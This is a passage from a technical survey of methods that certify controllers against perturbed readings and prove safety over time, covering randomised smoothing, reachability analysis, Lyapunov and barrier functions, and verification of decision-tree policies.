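### Randomised smoothing of one decision

Unlike bound propagation, which needs the network's weights, randomised smoothing only needs to run the controller. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every variable in the reading, records the controller's action, and repeats this many times. The smoothed controller takes the most frequent action.

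Suppose the controller chooses "push left" with probability p when noise is added to the reading s, and an attacker then shifts the reading by a vector δ of Euclidean length ε. The noisy readings now scatter around s + δ. The probability of "push left" falls furthest if the readings on which the controller pushes left form a region that has probability p around s and as little probability as possible around s + δ.

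The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about statistical tests, identifies the region. It consists of the points where the shifted density is smallest relative to the original one. If z is the noise measured from s, the ratio of the two densities is

exp((2δ·z − ε²) / 2σ²)

This ratio depends only on how far z points in the direction of δ, so the worst region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the region to have probability p around s, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from s in the direction of the attack, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The attack moves the centre of the noise towards this boundary by ε, which gives

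probability of "push left" after the attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

"Push left" is guaranteed to keep its majority under any perturbation smaller than the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to the observation and p is the probability of "push left" under that noise. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.128. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this guarantee for classifiers in 2019.

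A program usually has to estimate p from samples, which limits the radius it can certify. If all of 1,000 noisy readings lead to "push left", p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. The certified radius is then 0.275, however stable the controller is. The error covered in each reading is smaller when all readings may be wrong at once. Errors of up to r in each of four readings can have a combined length of 2r, so a radius of 0.128 covers errors of up to 0.064 per reading. For an image of 84 × 84 pixels, the radius is divided by 84 instead of 2.

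The derivation does not depend on the controller's internal structure, so it applies to decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks. For a single tree, a program can compute p exactly. Because the noise in each variable is independent, the probability of landing in a leaf box is a product of one-variable probabilities, and summing these products over all leaves with the same action gives p. For example, for the tree that pushes right whenever ω > 0, at ω = 0.05 with σ = 0.1, p is 0.69 and the certified radius is 0.05, the same as the tree's exact radius.

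However, the certificate applies to the smoothed controller, which may choose different actions from the original. Suppose a tree pushes left only when ω is between 0.04 and 0.06. At ω = 0.05, only 8% of the noisy readings fall in this range, so the smoothed controller pushes right, with a certified radius of 0.14. If pushing left is correct in this range, the smoothed controller is certified to take the wrong action.

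### Attackers who adapt

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the derivation for one decision cannot be applied to a whole run by treating all its readings as one long input. Suppose a controller adds Gaussian noise to each reading before acting. An attacker who sees the cart move right can infer that the first noise value was probably positive, and may shift the second reading only in that case. The second shift then depends on the first noise value, so the noisy readings no longer follow a Gaussian distribution around one shifted centre.

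Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds anyway, with a budget B for the whole run in place of ε. If δₜ is the shift at step t, the attacker must satisfy

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …) ≤ B

If a yes-or-no outcome, such as "the pole is still up after 200 steps", has probability p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The proof first shows that an attacker gains nothing by choosing shifts at random. The next step concerns the last two shifts, with everything before them fixed. Gaussian noise is distributed the same way in every direction, so only the combined length of these two shifts matters, and the attacker can move the whole remaining budget into the earlier one without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this step from the end of the run to the beginning leaves a single shift of length B in the first reading. The attacker then has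 no earlier noise to adapt to, so the derivation for one decision applies.

The guarantee weakens quickly with the length of the run. Suppose a smoothed controller with σ = 0.2 balances the pole for 200 steps in 99% of runs without an attack. With an attack budget of B = 0.2, it succeeds in at least 91% of runs, but this budget allows a shift of just 0.014 per step if spread evenly. A shift of 0.05 at every step requires B = 0.05 × √200 ≈ 0.71, which lowers the guarantee to 11%.

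### Certified reward with policy smoothing

In Kumar and colleagues' method, policy smoothing, the controller draws noise once per step and acts on the result without taking a vote, so it needs almost no extra computation. In cart-pole, the expected score is the sum, over all 200 steps, of the probability of surviving to that step. They estimate each probability from 10,000 runs, apply the formula to each estimate, and add the results. To be 95% confident in the sum, they estimate each probability with 99.975% confidence.

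They also tested Mountain Car, in which a car with a continuously adjustable force has to climb a hill within 999 steps. They also used two Atari games, 250 steps of Freeway and a single round of Pong, which usually lasts about 100 steps. The Atari games randomly varied how long the program held each action. Without this variation, a controller could have memorised a winning sequence of actions and ignored its readings, which would have made it perfectly robust to false readings.

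In cart-pole and one-round Pong, the smoothed controllers' certified average reward against any attacker within the budget was higher than the reward unprotected controllers achieved under attack. The smoothed controllers did far better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. They showed that the certificate formula cannot be improved without further assumptions by constructing a one-step game in which an attacker reduces the reward to exactly the guaranteed minimum.

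Policy smoothing failed on a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points. The formula allows for games in which one early error ruins all later reward, but in Pong each round has little effect on the next. To disrupt every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Certifying against that budget requires the noise level σ to grow at the same rate, but a player can't tolerate more noise in a longer game.

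The method needs many runs but no equations for the system. At the speeds Kumar and colleagues report, 10,000 cart-pole runs take about half an hour, and 10,000 full games of Pong take 11 to 13 hours. If these runs take place in a simulator, the certificate holds for the simulator. Replacing the network with a decision tree would not change the procedure.

### Percentiles and search in CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, limit the error at each step instead of over the whole run. Their certificate for a single action averages the Q-values over the noise. They rescale these averages so that the lowest and highest possible Q-values become 0 and 1. If q₁ and q₂ are the two best results, the certified radius is

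(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

If Q-values range from 0 to 10 and the two highest averages are 8 and 6, the radius for σ = 0.1 is 0.029. If the range is 0 to 100, the same averages give a radius of 0.0075. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of states and clip outputs to that range.

Wu and colleagues use percentiles to certify total reward. Suppose the attacker may shift each of H readings by up to ε, and ε√H equals σ. The median reward under attack is then at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack, because Φ(−1) is about 0.16. If a smoothed cart-pole controller scores 200 in at least 85% of runs without an attack, its median score under this attack is still 200. They also bound the average reward. With these numbers, that bound would guarantee only about 40 points even if every run without an attack scored 200, because it relies on a crude limit on how quickly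 the reward can change.

Their proof treats the attacker's shifts as one long vector that does not depend on the noise. But the percentile bound also holds against adaptive attackers, because the theorem by Kumar and colleagues gives the same formula for them when B = ε√H.

CROP's other method for certifying reward is a search. At each state, it uses certified radii to list every action that an error of up to ε could cause, then follows each one to the end of the run. The lowest total reward on any path is a lower bound on the reward under attack. The search requires a deterministic environment, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce more than a million paths. Because the radii come from sampled noise, the bound holds only with a stated confidence, although Wu and colleagues call it an absolute lower bound.

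The CROP paper certified controllers from nine training methods. On Freeway, RadialRL, which trains against an upper bound on the worst-case loss, had the largest certified radii. On Pong, the largest radii came from the version of Zhang and colleagues' training that uses guaranteed bounds. Controllers that earned the same reward under attack sometimes had very different certificates. Over a wide range of error sizes, the search's lower bound on reward equalled the reward under attack, so the worst case was known exactly, up to the confidence of the sampling. On Pong, however, the search certified a non-zero reward only for small errors.

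### Sampled bounds and confidence levels

More recent probabilistic work has focused on unsafe actions and states. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they address robustness, safety or the mapping of unsafe regions, and include no category for certified reward. One of the surveyed methods, Online CBF (2025), monitors a controller while it runs and gives high-confidence safety guarantees over many steps. Another, PT-LiRPA (2025), combines sampling with linear relaxation to bound the probability of an unsafe action at a single step.

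Guaranteed limits on the hidden units are often too wide, so PT-LiRPA uses random inputs from the perturbation set to estimate narrower ones. With 4,603 uniform samples, there is 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the perturbation set gives a unit a value above the largest one sampled. This claim is false only if every sample misses the 0.1% of the set with the highest values, which has a probability of 0.999⁴⁶⁰³, or about 1%.

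Suppose a certificate states with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of inputs break a given limit. The 99% describes how reliable the sampling is. If engineers repeated the procedure many times with new samples, at most about 1% of the resulting statements would be false. Neither percentage is the probability that the controller will act safely in use. The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so in a run with 200 certified decisions at 99% confidence each, up to two certificates may be false on average.

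A deliberate attacker can look for inputs that the samples missed. A hidden unit that adds four readings, each between −1 and 1, can reach 4, but it exceeds 3.21 on only 0.1% of possible inputs. A program that relies on sampled limits might therefore certify an action that an attacker can change by pushing all four readings to their maximum. Ordinary sensor errors can have the same effect if they share a cause. For example, if heat makes all four sensors read too high, large errors occur together far more often than in uniform samples.

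## Proving neural controllers safe over time

A proof about a whole trajectory has to account for every state the system might be in. Most methods either follow the set of possible states through time or look for a function of the state whose values rule out dangerous trajectories. Either way, the guarantee holds only for the model of how the system moves.

### Following a set of states forward

Suppose a controller reads a cart's position x and moves the cart by u = −0.8x at every step. The cart starts between −1 and 1, and its next position is x + u. Forward reachability computes where the cart can go. At each step, a verifier bounds the action over the current set of positions, applies the equations of motion to these positions and actions, and encloses the result in a simple shape such as a box. The next step starts from that box. If no box overlaps a forbidden region before the horizon,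 the cart cannot be in one at any of these steps.

The enclosure can be far too large. Interval arithmetic bounds the action between −0.8 and 0.8, so it bounds the next position between −1.8 and 1.8, although the true range is −0.2 to 0.2. The bound is loose because it combines position 1 with action 0.8, which the controller takes only at position −1. Each later step starts from the oversized box and enlarges it in the same way, so after five steps the box extends to ±18.9, while the cart is within 0.0004 of the centre.

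Splitting the set into pieces reduces this error. The next box runs from −1 to 1 with two pieces, from −0.6 to 0.6 with four, and from −0.4 to 0.4 with eight. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, because four pieces per variable make 256 boxes for a system with four variables and almost 17 million for one with 12.

Tracking how the action depends on the position often takes less computation than splitting. The linear bounds that certify single decisions also track this dependence. Here they give u = −0.8x exactly, so the next position is 0.2x and the range is correct without any splitting. For most networks the upper and lower bounds differ, and the gap between them adds error at every step.

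A different error appears when the set turns. Suppose two variables x and y start between −1 and 1, and each step rotates them:

x' = 0.6x − 0.8y, y' = 0.8x + 0.6y

The true set is always a square of the same size, but one step tilts it, and the smallest upright box around it then extends to ±1.4. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives ±1.96, and after five steps the box extends to ±5.4, even though no point of the true set is ever more than 1.42 from the origin. Researchers call the box's growth the wrapping effect.

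Zonotopes avoid it in this example. A zonotope is a centrally symmetric polytope, which a program stores as a centre and a list of edge directions. The program can rotate the square exactly by rotating its two edge directions to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Nonlinear dynamics add an approximation error at each step, which the program covers with extra edge directions. The list eventually becomes too long, so the program merges entries, which makes the enclosure looser again.

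A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the remaining error. For a pendulum with an angle θ of at most 0.5 radians, replacing sin θ with θ causes an error of up to 0.021. The polynomial θ − θ³/6 is accurate to within 0.0003, which greatly reduces the error that accumulates over the run.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call the box-by-box calculation concrete reachability. Their symbolic version computes linear bounds on each later state in terms of the starting state, which preserves the relations between variables and between steps. The symbolic version still needs the boxes from the concrete one, because they give the range over which each linear bound must hold.

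### Errors in the readings

An input error changes what the controller sees but leaves the system where it is. Suppose the cart's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2. For true positions between −1 and 1, the verifier has to bound the action over readings between −1.2 and 1.2, while the equations of motion still start from the true positions. With an error e the next position is

x' = x − 0.8(x + e) = 0.2x − 0.8e

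which lies between −0.36 and 0.36. It would be wrong to enlarge the set of true positions to ±1.2 and assume perfect readings. That calculation gives ±0.24, which leaves out positions the cart can actually reach, so a proof based on it could be false.

The limit falls from 0.36 to 0.232 and then to 0.206 over further steps, approaching 0.2. A cart that starts within 0.2 of the centre stays there forever, even if the sensor is wrong at every step. A set that the system cannot leave is called invariant, and finding one extends a proof about a single step to all future steps.

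Wang and colleagues, who studied cart-pole with persistent errors in the angle reading, search for such a set. They start with a trial limit on the readings and use a verifier to find a limit on the action. For a linear system, they can then add up the largest effect all past errors and actions could have on the current reading. In the cart example, an error of 0.2 shifts the next position by at most 0.16, the one after by 0.032, and so on, for a total of 0.2. If the resulting limit on the readings is no larger than the trial limit, no reading can be the first to exceed the trial limit. If it is larger, they raise the trial limit and try again.

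This sum is infinite for cart-pole without a controller, because a slight lean grows until the pole falls. Wang and colleagues therefore split the network's output into a remainder and a linear part that stabilises the pole. They treat the linear part as belonging to the system and bound only the remainder.

On the linear approximation of cart-pole, they proved that angle errors of up to about 0.074 degrees can never move the pole more than 0.7 degrees from upright. A standard method based on the network's Lipschitz constant gave no guarantee for errors above 0.014 degrees. The attack that excited the loop's resonance produced a swing of 0.44 degrees with errors of 0.07 degrees, so the true worst case for errors of that size is between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees.

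The proof assumes that the pole starts upright and at rest, and that the system is linear apart from a modelling error of known maximum size. For an unknown system, Wang and colleagues estimated this maximum by fitting 100 models to resampled simulation data. They expect the estimate to hold only with high probability, so the certificate is no longer a strict proof.

### Working backwards from danger

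A program can also work backwards from a target region to find the states that lead there. With errors or disturbances, the states that must reach the target are only some of those that may reach it. Suppose the target is every position within 0.3 of the centre, and the cart has the faulty sensor described above. From any position up to 0.7 from the centre, the next position is inside the target whatever the error. From positions between 0.7 and 2.3 from the centre, it depends on the error. If the target is a goal, only the states that must reach it are useful, so a safe approximation can omit some of them but cannot include any others. If the target is forbidden, the program needs all the states that may reach it, so the approximation can include extra states but cannot omit any.

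Hamilton–Jacobi analysis uses a grid of states to determine whether errors could force the system into a forbidden region before the time horizon. It assigns each state the smallest distance from the region that any sequence of errors could force in that time, counting distances inside the region as negative. At the horizon, this value is the current distance. The analysis then works backwards in time, assuming at each grid point the error that lowers the value fastest. A state is safe if its value at the start time is positive.

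The standard theory assumes a controller that knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid this assumption by fixing the controller first, so that sensor errors and other disturbances are the only remaining inputs. For a neural controller, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the action over all possible readings at each grid point, then assume the worst action within those bounds.

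In their first test, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images. The steering rule is a short formula, so they could find the worst error at each point exactly. From the tested starting state, the aircraft stayed within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds, provided that the network's errors stayed within bounds that covered 99.68% of its errors on the test images. With bounds covering 99.7%, the original steering rule failed, but other settings of its two parameters were still safe. Each computation took at most two seconds.

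In another test, Lin and colleagues compared their Hamilton–Jacobi method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets. A rover with three state variables had to avoid an obstacle. Its controller was a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and its position error was up to 0.5 metres in each direction. Over a half-second horizon, NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as the Hamilton–Jacobi one. At 2.5 seconds the ratio was 3.2, mostly because of the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the Hamilton–Jacobi method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

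The grid limits this approach to systems with few variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and 12 would need 10²⁴. The solver also computes the values numerically, so a strict proof would require a bound on the numerical error. Both tests assume known equations of motion and a fixed maximum for every sensor error.

### Combining forward and backward analysis

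A program can also follow the starting states forward for part of the horizon and the target backwards for the rest, as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes. To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC checks that the last forward set lies inside a set of states that are guaranteed to reach the goal. To prove that the system avoids a forbidden region, FABRIC checks that no forward set touches the region and that the last one contains no state that may still reach it.

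FABRIC uses mixed-integer programs to bound the set of states that may reach a target. The programs encode the network, piecewise-linear bounds on the equations of motion, and the requirement that the next state is in the target. A solver finds the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable, which gives a box containing these states. At first the bounds on the equations of motion are loose because they have to hold over the system's whole operating range. FABRIC then repeats the calculation with bounds that only have to hold over the box it has just found, and continues until the box hardly shrinks.

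To find states that must reach a goal, the FABRIC method that did best on most tests samples points from that box and keeps those whose next state is in the goal. It fits a smaller box inside the region these points span, then uses forward reachability to check that every state in the smaller box reaches the goal. The samples are used only to choose the smaller box, so the result is still a proof.

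The tests used ReLU controllers of three sizes on each of three systems. TORA is a cart that a rotating actuator must stabilise, Unicycle is a simplified car, and Attitude is a rotating rigid body.

| System | Variables | Steps (forward + backward) | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
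| Unicycle | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 s | 261–385 s | 260–409 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 s | 7,350–10,659 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

One run of forward analysis covers both questions, so a fair comparison adds together FABRIC's times for the two. By that total, FABRIC was two to four times as fast as forward analysis on Unicycle, about half as fast on Attitude, and several times slower on TORA. The backward part saves time only when the forward steps it replaces are slow enough, and the engineer has to choose in advance how to divide the steps between forward and backward analysis. All three proofs assume that the system is known and moves in discrete steps, and that any disturbance stays within a stated set.

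### Collisions in closed-loop ACAS Xu

Verifiers have proved many properties of single decisions by the ACAS Xu networks, but none of these properties rules out a collision. In 2022, Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions to test whether the aircraft could reach one. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which left a finite number of decisions to examine. Whenever they could not prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer. Eventually they found starting situations in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision.

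The analysis that found the collisions used only assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and manoeuvred ideally, and the other aircraft flew straight. These assumptions would seriously weaken a proof of safety, but they make the collisions more convincing, because a system that fails in such easy conditions is not safe in general. The neural networks analysed were trained to replace the lookup table of an early ACAS Xu prototype, so the result does not show that deployed versions are unsafe.

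### Branch and bound over the whole loop

CLIPPER, the program that Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, treats the whole run as one large network by copying the controller and the equations of motion for every time step and connecting the copies in sequence. It encloses each nonlinear term in the equations between two flat surfaces with adjustable slopes, much as linear relaxation encloses a ReLU between two lines. Bound propagation can then run from the last step back to the starting state.

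If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the problem on a ReLU in any copy of the controller or on the range of any state variable at any step. In a test with 96 pieces on Unicycle and Attitude, splitting states midway through the run gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, but took 15% to 25% more time.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the neural-control benchmarks of the 2025 ARCH competition, an annual comparison of tools that verify dynamical systems. The competition poses these problems in continuous time, but the researchers converted them to discrete time for a common comparison and ran all the tools themselves, so the times below are not official competition results. The table gives times in seconds for the eight problems whose requirement holds.

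| System | Variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | 3,941 |
| Attitude | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | failed | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | failed | unsupported |
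| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |

OvertPoly, which translates the entire loop into a mixed-integer program, is CLIPPER's closest predecessor and the forward method in the FABRIC tests. It accepts only ReLU controllers. CORA uses zonotopes and related shapes, which probably explains why it was faster on Unicycle and the two navigation problems, where the vehicle's turns rotate the set of states. CLIPPER reports boxes, so it must split more often for the same precision. On Attitude, which has six variables, CORA could not complete the proof.

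Both navigation problems have the same robot and network architecture, but the second network was trained adversarially, which made it more robust. CLIPPER verified it eight times as fast as the first, and CORA 36 times as fast. Training for robustness at single decisions can therefore make proofs of safety over time much faster too, though one pair of networks is little evidence.

The docking problem has only four variables and linear equations of motion, but every tool failed on it. The requirement limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. In one corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. An enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% would break the limit there, so the small margin is probably part of the difficulty.

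### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Reachability analysis has to follow the system through every step up to the horizon, whereas a proof with a Lyapunov function checks only one step and holds forever. The function V assigns each state a number, comparable to energy, that is zero at the balanced state and positive everywhere else. If each step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ, the system must approach balance. With κ = 0.1, for example, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 50 steps.

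The verifier cannot simply demand this decrease everywhere in a box B of states. In one corner of a cart-pole box the pole leans right and swings further right, and it may leave the box whatever the controller does. Li and colleagues therefore restrict the claim to states where V is below some level ρ. If g(x) is the state that follows x, the verifier has to prove for every x in B that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B

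If a state in the box has V below ρ, then the next state is also in the box with V below ρ, so the same argument applies at every step. The system therefore never leaves this set, and every trajectory that starts in it approaches balance.

Bounded errors w, such as sensor errors, weaken the requirement to

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) is never more than ν. The system then cannot leave the set with V ≤ ρ as long as ν/κ is at most ρ. For the cart with the faulty sensor, V can simply be the distance |x| from the centre. Each step removes 80% of this distance and the error adds at most 0.16, so ν/κ is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2. This is the same limit that the step-by-step calculation approached. With errors that never stop, the cart need not settle at the centre.

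For a continuous-time system, the verifier checks how fast V changes along each trajectory. It must also prove that no trajectory leaves through a side of the box while V is below the chosen level. Very close to the equilibrium, both V and its rate of change are almost zero, so even a small error in the bounds can prevent a proof. Li and colleagues exclude a small region there and prove that the system enters it and stays in it.

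A barrier function h proves that the system stays safe, without requiring it to settle anywhere. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. While h ≥ 0, its rate of change must be at least −αh for some positive constant α. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is one metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second when it is ten centimetres away. The permitted speed falls to zero at the wall, so the robot cannot cross it.

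These conditions are inequalities over a box, which α,β-CROWN can check by branch and bound. In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions, then verified them this way. Some of their controllers measured only part of the state and used a second network to estimate the rest, so the proof also had to cover the estimation error. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark consists of conditions of this kind. Li and colleagues give similar conditions for contraction, which requires any two nearby trajectories to move closer together.

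The hard part is finding a suitable function V. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the controller may still be stable, because another V might work. Training usually adjusts the two networks, searches for states that violate the condition, adds those states to the training data, and repeats.

### The model behind the proof

The ARCH times apply to discrete-time versions of the systems. Akinwande and colleagues produced these versions with Euler's method, which holds the rate of change at the start of each step constant until the end. The proof covers only the states at the ends of the steps. In the navigation problem each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so a robot could cut across the corner of the obstacle during a step without violating the discrete requirement.

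The length of the step can also change the system's behaviour. In TORA 1, the cart's position and velocity change at the rates

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃

where x₃ is the actuator's angle. Without the small last term, the real cart would swing back and forth with a constant amplitude. Each Euler step of one second, the length printed in the paper, increases that amplitude by a factor of 1.41. From the middle of the starting set, the cart reaches a position of about −2.65 at the third step, before the controller can have any effect on it. The requirement is to stay between −2 and 2, and every other permitted start violates it at the same step. Five of the six tools tested nevertheless certified the problem, so they presumably used a shorter step than the printed one.

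Most of these benchmarks also assume exact equations and perfect sensors. Unicycle allows a small disturbance to the car's acceleration, but its controller still reads the true state. A proof on such a benchmark therefore does not show how much sensor error the controller tolerates.

An engineer can account for errors in the model by adding a disturbance large enough to cover the difference between the equations and the real system. For the cart with the faulty sensor, suppose the predicted next position may be off by up to 0.05. The distance r that the cart can never exceed then must satisfy r = 0.2r + 0.16 + 0.05, so it grows from 0.2 to about 0.26. The engineer has to measure the real cart to confirm that 0.05 is large enough, because the verifier cannot check this from the equations.

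## Proving decision-tree policies safe over time

A program can compute a decision tree's robustness radius at the current state exactly by comparing that state with every leaf box. But analysing the same tree over a whole trajectory can be as hard as analysing any computer program. A cart-pole tree with three leaves has three possible cases at one decision, but 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) possible sequences of leaves over 25 decisions. Most of these sequences never occur, but a verifier has to determine which ones do.

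The exact algorithm for one decision also relies on boxes. The states that reach one leaf fill a box, but the system's motion usually tilts that box, so the thresholds at the next decision cut it at an angle to its sides.

### A tree that simulates a computer

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina et al., 2023) shows that verifying a decision-tree policy is hard even when the equations of motion are trivial. In the paper's simplest system, the action is the change in the state, so a tree that chooses u in state x moves the system to x + u. The verifier has to decide whether every trajectory from a given starting set reaches a goal without first entering a forbidden region. The paper proves that this is undecidable without a time limit, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such system.

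The proof encodes a simple kind of computer, called a two-counter machine, as a decision tree. The machine has two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions, and with enough instructions it can carry out any computation. The controlled system has three state variables, one for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction. The tree first tests which instruction is current. If instruction 3 is "add 1 to the first counter", its leaf holds the action (1, 0, 1), which raises the first counter by 1 and moves on to instruction 4. If instruction 3 is "go to instruction 1 if the first counter is zero", the tree tests that counter. If it is zero, the leaf holds (0, 0, −2), which jumps back to instruction 1. Otherwise the leaf holds (0, 0, 1), which moves on to instruction 4. The stop instruction sets the instruction number to 0, which is the goal. A verifier that could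 always decide whether this system reaches its goal could also decide whether any program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. To look for a violation, a program can guess a starting state and follow it, storing only the current state and a step counter. A counter that runs to a billion needs just 30 bits. For the other half of the proof, Schilling and colleagues simulate a computer whose memory is only as long as its input. One state variable represents each memory cell, and two more hold the machine's internal state and its position in memory. A machine with three internal states, three cells and four symbols becomes a tree with 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 leaves. (The paper gives the size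 of the tree as a sum of these numbers, but its own example shows that it is a product. The proof still works.)

The undecidability and PSPACE results describe worst cases, so they do not imply that 200 steps of cart-pole must be hard to verify. The undecidability proof uses counters that can grow without limit, whereas a cart stays on a short track. The PSPACE proof uses a variable for every memory cell and a horizon that grows exponentially with the number of cells. But unless P = PSPACE, the results rule out a fast exact method that works for every tree, like the one for single decisions. Verification is no easier in theory for neural controllers, which Schilling and colleagues note can also simulate any computer.

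Safety over unlimited time is easier to prove when the number of states is finite, because a search eventually runs out of new states. Schubert and Höller (2026) verify tree ensembles this way in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, on tasks whose variables are integers within fixed limits.

### Writing the whole loop as one formula

Bastani and colleagues had already proved some small trees safe in 2018. Their simplified Pong has one paddle, at the bottom of the screen, and a ball that bounces off the other three sides. In each region of the state space, a linear rule determines how the ball and the tree-controlled paddle move. For every time step, a formula contains one condition per region, requiring the next state to follow that region's rule if the game is in that region. The printed formula joins these conditions with "or", which would leave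 the next state almost unconstrained, but all of them have to hold. The solver Z3 then searches for a game that satisfies the formula and violates the safety property.

The game has no time limit, so the proof uses an argument that can be repeated. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the same argument applies from its new position, and the controller never loses.

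Z3 found a start near the edge of the screen from which the 31-node tree loses, even though the tree had played 50 perfect test games. The tree was taking a clearly bad action in the region that led to this loss, so the researchers added a test at the root that selects a safer one. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also removed the counterexample without changing the tree. Each check took less than 5 seconds. The original network did not lose from this start, but the researchers had no way to find out whether it loses from others.

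The cart-pole proof has no repeating argument and covers only the first ten steps. It uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion to show that a tree with a single test keeps the pole up for those steps. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete it. At the usual 0.02 seconds per step, ten steps last 0.2 seconds. With the standard cart-pole's force, a controller that always pushed the wrong way could tip the pole by roughly 0.3 radians in that time, so the proof rules out gross mistakes but not those that take longer to tip the pole.

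Each extra step in a proof of this kind adds another copy of the controller to the formula. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023), which converts networks into trees that compute the same function, describes an alternative that takes less computation. A solver finds a rectangle that contains all the states reachable after a few steps, then starts a new formula from that rectangle. Each formula stays small, but the error in each rectangle carries over to the next.

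Bastani and colleagues also proved stability, meaning that the pole returns to the balanced position. A tree that can only push left or right at full force cannot be stable, because it pushes the cart even when the pole is perfectly balanced. They therefore used a three-node tree with a linear function of the state in each leaf. Near the balanced position only one leaf is active, so the tree acts as a single linear controller, and an optimisation program can find a quadratic Lyapunov function for it. They verified stability in 3.9 seconds, for a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, over a region that includes every state with all four variables within 0.03 of zero.

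The paper's argument for this region has a gap. It takes the states from which the linear controller is stable and keeps those inside the leaf's box. But a trajectory that starts in the box might leave it before reaching balance, and the tree would then switch to another leaf's controller. The proof is complete only for a region inside the box that trajectories cannot leave, such as a small enough level set of the Lyapunov function.

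### Cutting the set of states at the thresholds

Schilling and colleagues published the first algorithm that verifies tree controllers in continuous time, so its proofs also cover the motion between decisions. The tree reads the state once per control period and holds its action until the next reading.

The algorithm passes the set of initial states down the tree. If the whole set lies on one side of a test, it follows that branch. Otherwise the algorithm splits the set at the threshold and sends one piece down each branch, so every piece that reaches a leaf has a single action. A Taylor model then encloses the motion of each piece throughout the control period, and the algorithm passes the states at the end of the period back to the top of the tree.

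Suppose a cart starts within 0.1 of the centre, and a decision tree with one test moves it left by 0.5 if x > 0 and right by 0.5 otherwise. The threshold splits the starting set in half. The right half moves to positions between −0.5 and −0.4, and the left half to positions between 0.4 and 0.5. Each half now lies entirely on one side of the threshold, so the next step moves both back to the original set without splitting them again. No new states can appear after that, so the cart stays within 0.5 of the centre forever.

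Schilling and colleagues use the same kind of check to extend some proofs to unlimited time. They also prove that their algorithm finds the exact set of reachable states if it computes every cut and every motion exactly. In practice, the cuts cause most of the error. A Taylor model can have curved sides, which make the part beyond a threshold hard to describe, so the algorithm replaces the set with its enclosing box before cutting. It can skip the cut if all the leaves the set reaches hold the same action.

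If a tree has ℓ leaves, each set of states can split into as many as ℓ pieces at every decision, so there may be ℓᵏ pieces after k decisions. Schilling and colleagues found that the size of the tree matters less than how often a set of states lies across a boundary between actions.

### Why smooth controllers keep sets together

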